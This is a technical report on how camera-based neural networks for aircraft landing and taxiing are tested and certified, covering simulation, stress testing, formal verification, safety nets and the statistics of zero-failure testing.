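LARD 2.0 also leaves out night, cloud, fog, rain and snow. Tests in those conditions will have to rely on the two flight simulators, which can render them. But in clear weather, X-Plane's images transferred worst to the other sources. Chigot and colleagues' result suggests that X-Plane's images can still transfer to real photographs, though neither team compared its fog with real fog. Bougacha and colleagues plan to add weather, night and seasonal changes.

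### Generating scenarios from an ODD

Scenarios drawn at random seldom fall exactly on a limit, so testers need a way to generate ones that do. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes a method under development at DLR. Engineers first build a model of the operational design domain (ODD), including the dependencies between parameters. Software then uses the model to generate scenarios inside the ODD and on its edges, and to measure how much of the ODD those scenarios cover.

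The scenarios run in SenSim2, DLR's simulation framework. Torens and Gupta use it to render daylight, rain, snow and fog with the game engine Unreal Engine 5. SenSim2 can also simulate other sensors such as lidar. During each run, a monitor compares the conditions with the ODD, and engineers can use the results to refine the limits.

The landing aid described earlier requires visibility of at least 1.5 times the distance to the runway. For a position 3 kilometres from the runway, a generator would set visibility to 4.5 kilometres to create an edge case and add the maximum permitted rain to create a corner case. Visibility of 4 kilometres at that position would be outside the ODD. If visibility stays at 4.5 kilometres throughout a simulated approach, it is exactly at the limit only when the aircraft is 3 kilometres from the runway. Engineers have to simulate approaches in other visibilities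 to test the limit at other distances.

Torens and Gupta do not report how well any detector performs in the simulated weather, or how closely that weather matches measurements.

### Checking the simulator against real flights

The most direct way to check a simulator is to recreate a real landing approach in it. Engineers fly the approach and record the aircraft's position, the camera settings and the visibility. They then render the same approach from these records and run the frozen detector on both sets of images. If the detector makes larger errors on one set, either the simulation or the recorded data are inaccurate.

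Simulation is easiest to match to reality with small aircraft in controlled surroundings. *FalconWing* (2025) reports ten automatic landings by a small indoor aircraft, repeated in simulation from the same starting positions. *FalconGym* (2025) compared errors in a quadcopter's estimated position and found an average of 26 centimetres in simulation and 27.3 centimetres in reality. The 5% difference is encouraging, but neither experiment tested simulated fog.

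Without good records of a flight, simulated images may not match the real ones exactly. In *Training Datasets Generation for Machine Learning* (2024), researchers used Airbus's simulator SurRender to reproduce the Moon landing of China's Chang'e 3 probe. They did not try to reproduce the real images exactly, because they had to estimate the probe's path from the directions its camera pointed and their terrain models had limited detail.

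Zhu and colleagues could not match approaches because confidentiality restricted their access to flight recordings. Instead, they compared simulated images with 469 real ones from the first LARD dataset and YouTube videos. The aircraft's position and the conditions were unknown for many of the real images. They checked whether a simulated image of, say, a desert airport resembled real desert airports more than coastal, mountain or urban ones. An image passed if it resembled its own category more than at least two of the other three. In five selected runs of the analysis, between 90.1% and 94.8% of the 404 simulated images passed.

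This test is lenient because a random ranking of the four categories would pass half the time. Simulated coastal images from the middle of the approach did no better than a random ranking in four of the five runs, with a pass rate of 48.8%. The categories describe scenery, so a simulator could do well even if its fog were unrealistic. Zhu and colleagues do not present the score as a safety threshold, and they say that simulated data cannot replace validation with real flights.

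Comparing a detector's errors gives more useful evidence than comparing appearance. The best example for runways comes from the FAA's research project with Daedalean, described in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021). The project's network estimates the runway's geometry in an image, including the distance in pixels from the runway's threshold to its vanishing point, where its sides would meet if extended. The table gives the errors in that distance partway through training. The last column gives the share of errors no larger than the standard deviation the network estimated. That share should be about 68%.

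| Images | Median error (pixels) | 95% of errors are below (pixels) | Within the network's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.8 | 7.1 | 87% |
| Real, random frames from approaches used in training | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| Real, whole approaches left out of training, Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| Real, whole approaches left out of training, Brno | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Real, runways left out of training | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

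The 95% figure for random real frames is 2.6 times the simulated one. Part of the difference may come from the labels, which are exact in simulation but drawn by hand on real images. Errors increased far more on unfamiliar runways, where the network's estimates of its own errors were also much too low. Tests in a simulator that reproduced only familiar runways, even perfectly, would not have revealed this problem.

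The gap between a detector's performance on simulated and real images may be larger at the visibility limit than in clear weather. Suppose a detector must find 90% of runways in 4 kilometres of visibility. It finds 97% in simulated images of clear weather, 95% in matched real images, and 92% in simulated images with 4 kilometres of visibility. Subtracting the two-point gap measured in clear weather from 92% gives 90%, which just meets the requirement. But if the gap grows to five points in haze, because the simulator renders haze less accurately than clear air, the real figure is 87% and the detector fails.

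Engineers can look for such growth by flying matched approaches in moderate haze. If the detector performs as badly in a real visibility of 6 kilometres as in a simulated visibility of 5, the simulator understates the effect of haze, and simulated visibilities should be multiplied by 1.2. A simulated limit of 4 kilometres then corresponds to a real one of about 4.8. Applying the same correction to thicker haze is still an assumption, but a more credible one if the factor is the same at 10, 8 and 6 kilometres.

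### The FAA's flights with Daedalean

The FAA–Daedalean project ran from September 2020 to September 2021. The system has the three-stage design that LARD 2.0 later adopted, and takes 12-megapixel images. The last stage also needs the runway's width from a database to calculate the aircraft's position. Other software smooths the results over time.

Daedalean trained and validated the second-stage network with more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports and 30,000 simulated images. Labelling a real image took about 20 seconds, so 200,000 took about 1,100 hours. The team did not build a separate test set, partly because of the work it would have taken.

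The operating limits covered distances from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the runway, with the sun at least 5 degrees above the horizon and visibility of at least 4 kilometres. The requirements also set numerical ranges for image brightness, sharpness and contrast.

On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 with a camera under its wing made two flights in Florida with FAA observers. Balduzzi and colleagues count 18 approaches.

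| Approaches | Runway in the training data | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | Midday, clear with scattered cloud | Accurate guidance, with brief losses of the runway during deliberate hard turns |
| 4 | No | Midday, clear with scattered cloud | Good on two, no guidance on two |
| 3 | No | Low sun, severe glare | Good on all three |
| 7 | Yes, but very few images | Glare at first, then dusk | Useful guidance, starting later as the light faded |

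On the first approach, the system started guidance 1.9 nautical miles from the runway and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track most of the way. The two failures on the unfamiliar runway happened because a parallel runway came into view first, not because of weather. The system detected that its estimates were too uncertain and gave no guidance. Between airports, it briefly misidentified a river with two bridges as a runway.

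The dusk approaches were outside a declared limit because the sun's elevation was below 5 degrees. The system engaged at 1.4 nautical miles at first, and this distance shrank as the light faded but stayed above 1 nautical mile until the final landing, when the system did not engage at all. The FAA pilots reported that they could see the runway on that landing. The camera had a fixed aperture and a maximum exposure of 5 milliseconds, so its pictures were darker than the pilots' view. The same networks might have had a different limit with a different camera.

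Balduzzi and colleagues report no rain, fog or snow on either flight, and no approach near the visibility limit. When visibility is 4 kilometres, a runway seen from 2 nautical miles away keeps only about 6% of its contrast. These are probably among the hardest permitted conditions for the detector, and the flights, made on a clear day in Florida, provide no evidence of how it performs in them. The team had not finished the function for detecting out-of-distribution images, so it was switched off during the flights.

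The FAA has since sponsored work on how to argue that such systems are safe. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) use the example of a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the centreline after touchdown, and assume that its failure could be catastrophic. Because the system is hypothetical, the paper adds no flight results in bad weather.

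### Airbus's trials

Airbus has flown on a much larger scale. AIN (2020) reported more than 500 flights in the company's project for autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing (ATTOL). About 450 of them collected video for developing the algorithms, and six tested the automatic functions, with five take-offs and landings per flight. ATTOL's successor, DragonFly, included automatic landing and emergency diversion. Airbus (2023) announced that ground and flight tests of DragonFly had begun on an A350-1000.

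Airbus demonstrated its Vision Landing Application at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris in June 2026. The software analyses camera images of the runway to provide an independent source of position, which could allow automatic landings at airports without advanced ground equipment. Airbus (2026) describes it as research that is far from certification and reports no flights with it. The same account lists adverse weather among the problems DragonFly was meant to address, but gives no results for those conditions. It also does not give the weather for the ATTOL landings.

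The related Optimate project is closer to a weather trial. According to Euronews (2026), one of its three goals is to help pilots in poor visibility, such as heavy rain or fog. FlightGlobal reported that A350 flights were due to begin in early 2026 and would include a simulated weather diversion. The simulated diversion can test how the system chooses another airport, but the cameras still record the actual weather. In June, Airbus still described the automated gate-to-gate flight as a future step.

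### Why real data are thinnest near the limits

Even ordinary approach images are scarce. *LARD* (2023) reports that images taken in flight were very difficult to obtain, and that the matching position data were even harder to get. Near a weather limit, the right conditions are also rare and short-lived. Suppose visibility at an airport is between 4 and 4.5 kilometres for 0.5% of the year. That is about 44 hours, perhaps half of them in daylight, scattered over many days. Daedalean needed only three two-hour flights to record more than 40 approaches in Florida, so flying time is a smaller obstacle than having an aircraft, crew and camera ready when those conditions occur.

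Each approach also yields little evidence about a corner case. An aircraft flying at 90 knots covers the stretch from 2 to 1.9 nautical miles in 4 seconds. Daedalean's rate of six images a second gives 24 nearly identical pictures in that time, and the visibility may have changed before the next approach.

Flight rules and safety also restrict testing. In most controlled airspace in the United States, visual flight requires at least 3 statute miles (4.8 kilometres) of visibility, so testing in 4-kilometre visibility would require a special clearance or an instrument flight plan. Acubed's *The Promise of Synthetic Data and Simulation to Accelerate Autonomous Flight* gives this as a main reason for using simulation, which can reproduce conditions too dangerous for a test pilot.

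One way to avoid the danger is to put a recording camera on airliners that already land in fog using radio guidance. The camera would not affect the landing, and the airline would make the flight anyway. But of the nearly 4,000 airports that Airbus aircraft use, Acubed counted fewer than 100 with the ground equipment for the lowest-visibility landings. The foggy images would come mainly from well-equipped airports, while Airbus wants camera guidance for airports that lack such equipment.

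## Searching for failures and proving their absence

A simulator can run far more tests than crews can fly, but developers still have to decide which conditions to simulate. They can draw conditions at random, use an algorithm to search for failures, or try to prove mathematically that no input in a defined set causes one.

### Stability and robustness

EASA sets separate objectives for the stability and robustness of a trained model. Stability (LM-12) concerns small fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise. A runway detector is unstable if its bounding box jumps because a few pixels became slightly brighter. Robustness (LM-13) concerns adverse conditions, including snow or fog within the operational design domain (ODD), out-of-distribution inputs, and "adversarial" cases that do not follow from any requirement but may still disrupt the model. A detector whose box disappears in drizzle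 that the ODD permits is not robust.

The applicant has to verify stability across the whole ODD, including edge and corner cases. Objectives IMP-09 and IMP-10 require the applicant to repeat both checks on the version converted to run on the aircraft's computer. Objective LM-11 covers the stability of training, for example whether a few wrong labels or a different random starting point would produce a noticeably different model.

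Random sampling is a weak test of robustness when a failure occurs only if several adverse conditions coincide. Suppose a detector fails only when visibility, sun angle and rain are all in the worst 5% of their permitted ranges. If the three vary independently, one random test in 8,000 will include that combination. A thousand tests have a 12% chance of including it, and about 24,000 are needed for a 95% chance. Random sampling is much less likely to find a failure that depends on timing. If a collision requires a particular one-in-ten manoeuvre in each of ten consecutive seconds, only one random run in ten billion will contain that sequence.

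### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing turns the search for failures into a game against the system. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a simulator that contains the system and its surroundings. At each step, a search algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another aircraft, and the simulator moves forward. When the run ends, the algorithm receives a score and uses it to choose better disturbances next time. The total score is:

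score = Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) + R if the run ends in a failure, or − d if it does not

Here p(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability of disturbance xₜ in situation sₜ, R is a reward for reaching a failure, and d measures how far the run was from one. In collision avoidance, d is the closest distance between the aircraft, which lets the algorithm distinguish near misses from wide ones and search towards a failure. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that fail, the most likely one scores highest. Three manoeuvres with a probability of 0.1 each contribute a total of −6.9, while a single manoeuvre with a probability of 0.0001 contributes −9.2, so a failure reached through the three manoeuvres scores higher.

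Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching record of the disturbances it has tried. The search returns most often to branches with high scores but keeps trying less-explored ones. The method does not need access to the system's internal workings. The FAA had supplied the collision avoidance software as a compiled program, so the algorithm chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator and replayed a sequence of seeds to return to an earlier point.

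The system was a prototype of ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X. Its decision tables come from numerical optimisation rather than training, but the same search would work on a neural network. All aircraft carried the system, and their pilots followed its advisories exactly, responding to the first after 5 seconds and to later ones after 3 seconds. The search controlled the rest of their flying. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

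The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, whose starting positions were drawn from an encounter model, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random simulation of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. The 18% and 25% are not failure rates, because the starting positions already made a near collision likely and the search then picked the worst manoeuvres. In large random simulations that Lee and colleagues cite, ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer near collisions than its predecessor, TCAS.

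In one ACAS X failure, two aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an instruction to climb, so the climb began from below the other aircraft. In another, three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and were all told to climb at the same rate, so they drew closer without separating vertically. The ACAS X developers already knew of this weakness and were working on it.

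The team also ran two simulators side by side and rewarded the search for finding encounters in which one system failed and the other did not. Of 2,700 starting positions, the search found 10 that led to a near collision only with ACAS X and 22 that led to one only with TCAS. Developers could use the same comparison after retraining a network to look for failures that the old version did not have.

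A failure found this way proves that the simulated system can fail, since anyone can replay it. Whether it matters in service depends on how well the simulator's probabilities match real flight. Lee and colleagues did not model the traffic alerts that warn pilots before an advisory, so sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft are probably rarer than their model implies. A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. The search found no near collision in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, either because there was none to find or because it missed one.

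### Searching through images

A camera image gives a search algorithm too many disturbances to choose from, because every pixel can change. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) reduced the choice to one number. A small neural network steered a simulated Cessna along a taxiway, using one image a second, shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels. At each step, a verification tool calculated the image change that would move the rudder furthest in a given direction without changing any pixel by more than a set limit. The search chose only the direction and, in some runs, the limit.

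In 400 ordinary runs under four cloud conditions, the aircraft stayed within about a metre of the centreline after 20 seconds. The search found that changing pixels by 2.8% of the brightness range could drive the aircraft off the taxiway, 10 metres from the centreline, but it found no failure at 2.7%. Random noise was far less effective. Even at 3.5%, with the worst of 5,000 samples used at each step, the aircraft stayed within 5 metres of the centreline.

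The successful disturbances steered the aircraft across the centreline in the gaps between the painted dashes, where the network was easiest to mislead. However, 2.7% is not a safe limit, because a better search might find smaller disturbances that also work. Real weather is also unlikely to produce these exact pixel patterns, so the experiment gives no estimate of how often the aircraft would leave a real taxiway.

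### TaxiNet

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched through conditions that could occur at a real airport. They tested TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system in which a network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a wing-mounted camera and a hand-written controller steers. They varied the time of day, cloud type, amount of rain, and the aircraft's starting position and heading. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the runway centreline, and had to come within 1.5 metres of it in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run.

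Failures were common enough to find by random sampling. In more than 4,000 runs in the X-Plane simulator, TaxiNet met the requirement in 55.2% and left the runway in 9.1%. The failures disappeared when the team replaced the network's estimates with the true values, so the network had caused them, not the controller.

Sorting the runs by condition revealed several causes. TaxiNet did badly in the early morning and where a crossing runway interrupted the markings. At 8 a.m., it performed much worse under dark stratus than under a clear sky, but at 2 p.m. the reverse was true. The clear afternoon images contained the aircraft's own shadow, and switching off shadows in the simulator removed the afternoon fluctuations. A developer who tested only the cloudiest permitted conditions would have missed this failure.

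Fremont and colleagues then retrained the network in three ways, with the same amount of data each time.

| Version | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly drawn conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with more images from the start of the runway and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

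The last version had the best overall score but was worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In a separate attempt, the team trained the second version further with added intersection images, and its success rate fell from 82% to 73%. A developer who fixes one failure therefore has to repeat the other tests. Guided search helped locate the weak spot. A method that gradually shifts its samples towards failures placed about 79% of its starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway, near the intersection at about 1,450 metres.

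Another approach works backwards from the failure. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) calculates the set of starting positions from which a taxiing aircraft will leave the runway. From some positions, the aircraft left the runway in the morning but not at night, apparently because a runway marking that had caused the network to make errors was no longer visible in the dark. From others, it left the runway only at night. Day and night therefore need separate tests, even if average performance is better in one of them. The calculation is slow because each position needs a rendered image. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) reports a time of about 19 hours for a five-dimensional grid and uses a learned approximation to reduce the number of images, which loses some certainty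 about the edges of the set.

### Formal verification

Formal verification uses a proof instead of testing samples. The developer defines a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, and a tool tries to prove that the network's output f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. X usually contains infinitely many inputs, so the tool has to analyze ranges of inputs instead of checking each one.

The simplest method is interval propagation. Take a single neuron with two inputs and the output

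y = max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1)

and suppose that x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.2. The sum inside the brackets is smallest when x₁ is at its minimum and x₂ at its maximum: 0.8 − 0.6 + 1 = 1.2. It is largest in the opposite case: 1.2 − 0.3 + 1 = 1.9. Both values are positive, so the max function leaves them unchanged and y must lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If the requirement is that y stays below 2, this proves it for every permitted input. In a full network, the output range of each layer becomes the input range of the next.

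The ranges from interval propagation can become too wide. Suppose two neurons output the same value x, between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0, but interval propagation ignores the connection between the neurons and gives a range from −1 to 1. A proof can therefore fail even when the network meets the requirement. Exact methods avoid this problem by treating each neuron's two cases (zero or positive) separately, but the number of combinations can double with every neuron.

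Collision avoidance networks suit these methods because they have only a few inputs, such as distance, bearing and speed. A condition like "an intruder 2,000 to 3,000 feet directly ahead and closing" is a box with one range per input. If the proof fails for a network with five inputs, the tool can halve each range and try again on the 32 smaller boxes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so halving each range would create more than 10^924 boxes.

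*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the early solver Reluplex proved ten properties of prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the drone version. Such properties concern a single output, whereas safety depends on the whole encounter, in which each advisory changes the next input. Bak and Tran (2022) checked the whole sequence in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They rounded the aircraft's state to a grid, started from collisions and worked backwards. Whenever the proof failed, they made the grid finer, until they found collisions that also occurred without rounding and that the properties of single outputs had not ruled out.

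### Why "all foggy images" is not a set anyone can write down

Proving that a system will not fail in fog requires a mathematical description of every foggy image its camera might record. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established method describes the range of real images mathematically.

Giving each pixel its own range of values does not work as a way to specify haze for a proof. Suppose haze can raise a dark pixel from 60 to 140 on a 256-step scale. If each pixel can vary independently within its range, the set of images the proof must cover includes the hazy image but also images with speckle, stripes or a false runway. A detector will probably fail on some of those, so the proof would fail even if the detector handled haze correctly. Limiting each pixel to a change of one or two steps makes the set small enough for a proof, but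 the set then excludes the hazy image.

When the distances in a photograph are known, the fog formula from the earlier discussion of image restoration has only two variables, the fog's density and its brightness. A tool could in principle prove that the detector finds the runway in that photograph at every density up to a limit. The proof would not cover another photograph taken from a different position or in different light. EASA is referring to this restriction when it calls formal methods promising for robustness but so far "limited to local evaluations".

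Changes that affect the whole image in a simple way are the easiest to handle. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) adds one input to the network that brightens or darkens all pixels together, so a proof over brightness has one dimension instead of thousands. Contrast is harder because changing it multiplies the pixel values, and most tools handle only sums with fixed weights. The developer therefore has to fix either the image or the amount of contrast. For a fixed photograph, one input could also control blur by blending the sharp image into a blurred copy.

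Proofs still cover only small changes in the image. *VerifIoU* (2024) calculates how far a runway detector's box can drift from the true one when brightness changes. For a change of 0.002, which is half a step on a 256-step scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1, the guaranteed overlap between the boxes (IoU) fell to 0.34 in the worst image of one approach. The small test network was unstable when the aircraft was far from the runway. Part of the drop may come from loose bounds rather than the detector, but the brightness change was still much smaller than the 31-step loss of contrast between runway and grass in the earlier fog example.

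*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) covers changes of viewpoint, using a network that only decides whether a runway is present. To make the proofs feasible, it shrinks the LARD images to 32 by 32 pixels. It labels a runway as present if the runway fills more than 25 pixels and absent if the runway fills less than one, and drops the images in between. With a 60-degree field of view, a 45-metre-wide runway 6 kilometres away would be about a quarter of a pixel wide in such an image. The proofs therefore leave out the distant runways that haze affects most.

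Another strategy is to put a model of the camera in front of the network. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, express the camera's geometry as extra network layers, so that the input becomes the aircraft's position. This geometric model does not include haze or glare. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) instead trains a generative model to draw taxiway images from the aircraft's position and a few additional numbers that account for other variation. The generator and the controller together form one network with few inputs, so a tool can check whole taxiing runs.

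Better methods can prove more about the same controller. In one test in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the standard method could not prove that the aircraft was still safe after 3 seconds, but a method that analysed two steps at a time could. Proofs from either method cover only images that the image generator can produce. If its training images contained no fog, a proof of safety for every generated image provides no evidence about safety in fog.

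### Safety nets for collision avoidance networks

A safety net can compensate for a network's errors. Christensen and colleagues use a table that gives the correct advisory for every point on a grid of encounters. They train a network to reproduce the table, compare the two at every grid point, and store each error in a smaller table. In operation, the system checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there. The combined output is therefore correct at every grid point however poor the network is, although a worse network requires a larger error table.

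They built safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the simplified systems from the earlier work on deriving and covering an ODD.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of error tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

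Both safety nets would fit on a current flight management computer with 512 MB of memory. On a workstation, both respond in under a tenth of a millisecond, and updates are required only about once a second. Christensen and colleagues compare their sizes with at least 4 GiB for an ACAS X table, but much of the difference in size comes from the simpler task. A plain list with one byte for the correct advisory at each grid point would take about 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS, less than either safety net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VerticalCAS list to about 20 MiB.

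The guarantee holds only at the grid points. In operation, the system moves each encounter to the nearest grid point. The horizontal grid has points at 40,000 and 48,000 feet, so an intruder 43,000 feet away gets the advisory for 40,000. The original tables interpolated between points instead. An earlier safety net design included a proof of agreement over continuous boxes, but only for one time to closest approach and one pair of aircraft speeds.

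The simplified systems also differ greatly from the real ones. HorizontalCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots, whereas the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. On a comparable grid, the full system would have about 1.2 billion points per network instead of 53,792. Christensen and colleagues therefore present the sizes to demonstrate the method, not to estimate the sizes for a certified product.

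They argue that checking every grid point meets EASA's stability and robustness objectives, among others. Their argument for robustness within the declared ranges is strong with respect to agreement with the table, because the check includes every edge and corner case on the grid. Their argument for stability is weaker, because neighbouring grid points can have different advisories and sensor noise can move an encounter from one to the other. The safety net is therefore exactly as stable as the table it copies. The table must also be correct, since agreement with it does not prove that the aircraft will stay apart over a whole encounter.

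Safety nets need a finite list of inputs and a known correct answer for each. Collision avoidance has both because engineers calculated the table first, but a camera-based function has neither. Even Julian and colleagues' taxiway images, with only 128 pixels and 256 grey levels, allow about 10³⁰⁸ different pictures, too many to list.

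## How much testing a performance claim needs

Developers can't test a camera-based function on every possible image, so they have to estimate its failure rate from a sample of tests. Even a sample with no failures leaves some doubt about the true rate, though the doubt shrinks as the number of independent tests grows.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a runway detector has an unknown probability p of failing on any one approach, and the approaches are independent, so a failure on one makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely. The chance of n approaches without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean record has only a 5% chance:

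(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

A claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 approaches needs about 3,000 approaches without a failure. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740, and one that allows two needs about 6,300.

The detector is likely to pass only if it is much more reliable than claimed. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, it has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 approaches without a failure. For a 95% chance, the true rate has to be about 1 in 58,000.

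The developer also has to fix the detector's settings before the test. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) warns that choosing the operating point afterwards can make the result too optimistic. For a runway detector, the operating point is the minimum confidence score. A developer who lowers it until the detector misses no runways in the test images has fitted the detector to the test, and the 3/n limit no longer holds.

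The failure rate a developer has to demonstrate depends on the consequences of the failure. Balduzzi and colleagues class undetected wrong guidance as a major failure if the system only advises a pilot, but as catastrophic if it lands the aircraft by itself. For large aeroplanes, regulators generally expect catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing that by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure.

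A clean record also applies only to the mix of weather in the test. If dense fog occurs on 1% of approaches, about 30 of the 3,000 are foggy, and 30 clean approaches put the upper limit in fog at nearly 10%. The detector could fail on 9% of foggy approaches and still meet the overall claim, because 1% × 9% is 0.09%. Collecting 3,000 foggy approaches from ordinary traffic would take about 300,000 approaches in total. A fleet of 100 airliners with recording cameras, each landing four times a day, would need about two years. Test crews could look for fog and fly far fewer approaches, but many of those would come from the same few foggy mornings.

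### Why frames and repeated approaches are not independent

Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that collecting a million images from video would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, at six images a second, and that 20 people would need about six weeks to label them. If the images were independent, a million without a failure would support a claim of at most 3 failures per million images.

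Daedalean designed its system for the stretch from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the runway, which an aircraft flying at 90 knots covers in 68 seconds. In that time the camera records about 400 images of the same runway in the same light, so glare that hides the runway in one image probably hides it in the next. A million images would come from about 2,450 approaches. Counting each approach as one trial gives a limit of about 1.2 failures per 1,000 approaches. At 30 images a second, the camera would collect a million images in 9 hours, from about 490 approaches, and the limit would rise to about 6 per 1,000.

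Approaches to one runway on one day aren't independent, because they share the runway's surface and surroundings, much of the weather, and any dirt on the lens. Balduzzi and colleagues left one runway out of their network's error statistics because its errors were biased, probably for lack of training data, and would have distorted a later part of their analysis. A test of the failure rate would have to keep such a runway, because this kind of bias can affect every approach to it.

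A common formula estimates how many independent trials a set of grouped trials is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of approaches, m is the number in each group, such as one runway on one day, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If ρ is 0.3, 20 approaches in one group count as about 3 independent ones, and matching 3,000 independent approaches takes about 20,000 flown in groups of 20. Adding approaches on the same day soon helps very little, because even an unlimited number would count as no more than 1/ρ, or about 3.3, independent approaches.

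The formula is designed for estimating averages, so it is only a rough guide for rare failures. Developers also seldom know ρ in advance. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) takes a conservative Bayesian approach to the same problem in software testing. A developer with a fixed number of flying hours gets more evidence by spreading them over many runways and days.

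### Separate claims for many weather bins

A coverage check counts a bin of conditions as reached after one test, but supporting a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for that bin takes 3,000 tests. Supporting the same claim for each of 100 weather bins would take 300,000 tests. For the 76,416 combinations in the VerticalCAS coverage study, it would take about 229 million, which only simulation could supply.

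The total can grow further if the developer uses the results to set the limits. When every bin has to pass, a bad bin has at most a 5% chance of passing. A developer might instead keep the bins that pass and remove the others from the operational design domain (ODD). If 40 of the 100 bins have failure rates just above the requirement, about two of them will pass by luck and stay in the ODD. To keep the chance of any such mistake below 5%, the developer can divide the 5% among the 100 bins, a method called the Bonferroni correction. Each bin then needs 99.95% confidence, which takes ln 2,000 / 0.001, or about 7,600 tests.

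The requirement doesn't have to be equally strict in every bin. If the safety assessment allows a failure rate of 1 in 100 in fog, 300 independent foggy approaches are enough. If 1% of approaches are in fog, those failures add at most 1 in 10,000 to the overall rate.

### How automatic landing systems win approval

The European rules for conventional automatic landing systems, which steer by radio guidance signals, also accept a higher failure rate in the worst conditions. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) gives acceptable probabilities of a bad touchdown for two cases: when all variables follow their normal distributions, and when one of them is at its most adverse value.

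| Event | All variables vary normally | One variable at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 m beyond the threshold | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Touchdown too far along the runway | 1 in 1,000,000 (beyond 823 m) | 1 in 100,000 (beyond 914 m) |
| Outer landing gear more than 21 m from the centreline of a 45 m runway | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Load above the structural limit | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
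| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Under the zero-failure bound, a claimed failure rate of 1 in a million would need 3 million landings without a failure. Applicants typically fly about 100, which would support a claim of only 3 in 100. The rest of the evidence comes from simulated landings, and applicants use the flights to check that the simulation is accurate. In the simulation, they vary the wind, turbulence, weight, centre of gravity, flap setting, equipment tolerances and errors in the guidance signal. EASA supplies acceptable models of the wind and the guidance signal.

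A hundred flights can do this because each one yields a measurement as well as a pass or fail. Suppose the outer landing gear is 6 metres from the aircraft's centreline, so the aircraft may touch down up to 15 metres to either side. If the sideways errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, a 1 in a million probability of exceeding that limit corresponds to 4.9 standard deviations, so the standard deviation must be no more than about 3.1 metres. A hundred landings can measure the standard deviation to within roughly 14%, with 95% confidence. But they can't confirm that the distribution stays normal far from the centre, so the argument depends on a simulation that represents the causes of large errors.

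EASA also allows some extrapolation. Test flights should reach the steady wind limit used in the simulation. If the applicant can't find wind that strong, EASA may accept four landings in at least 80% of that speed, provided they match the simulation and show enough margin. For high airports, 10 to 15 landings at an elevation of 5,000 feet, combined with simulation, can support approval up to 8,000 feet. The allowance shrinks at higher elevations, and at 11,000 feet EASA gives no credit for simulation.

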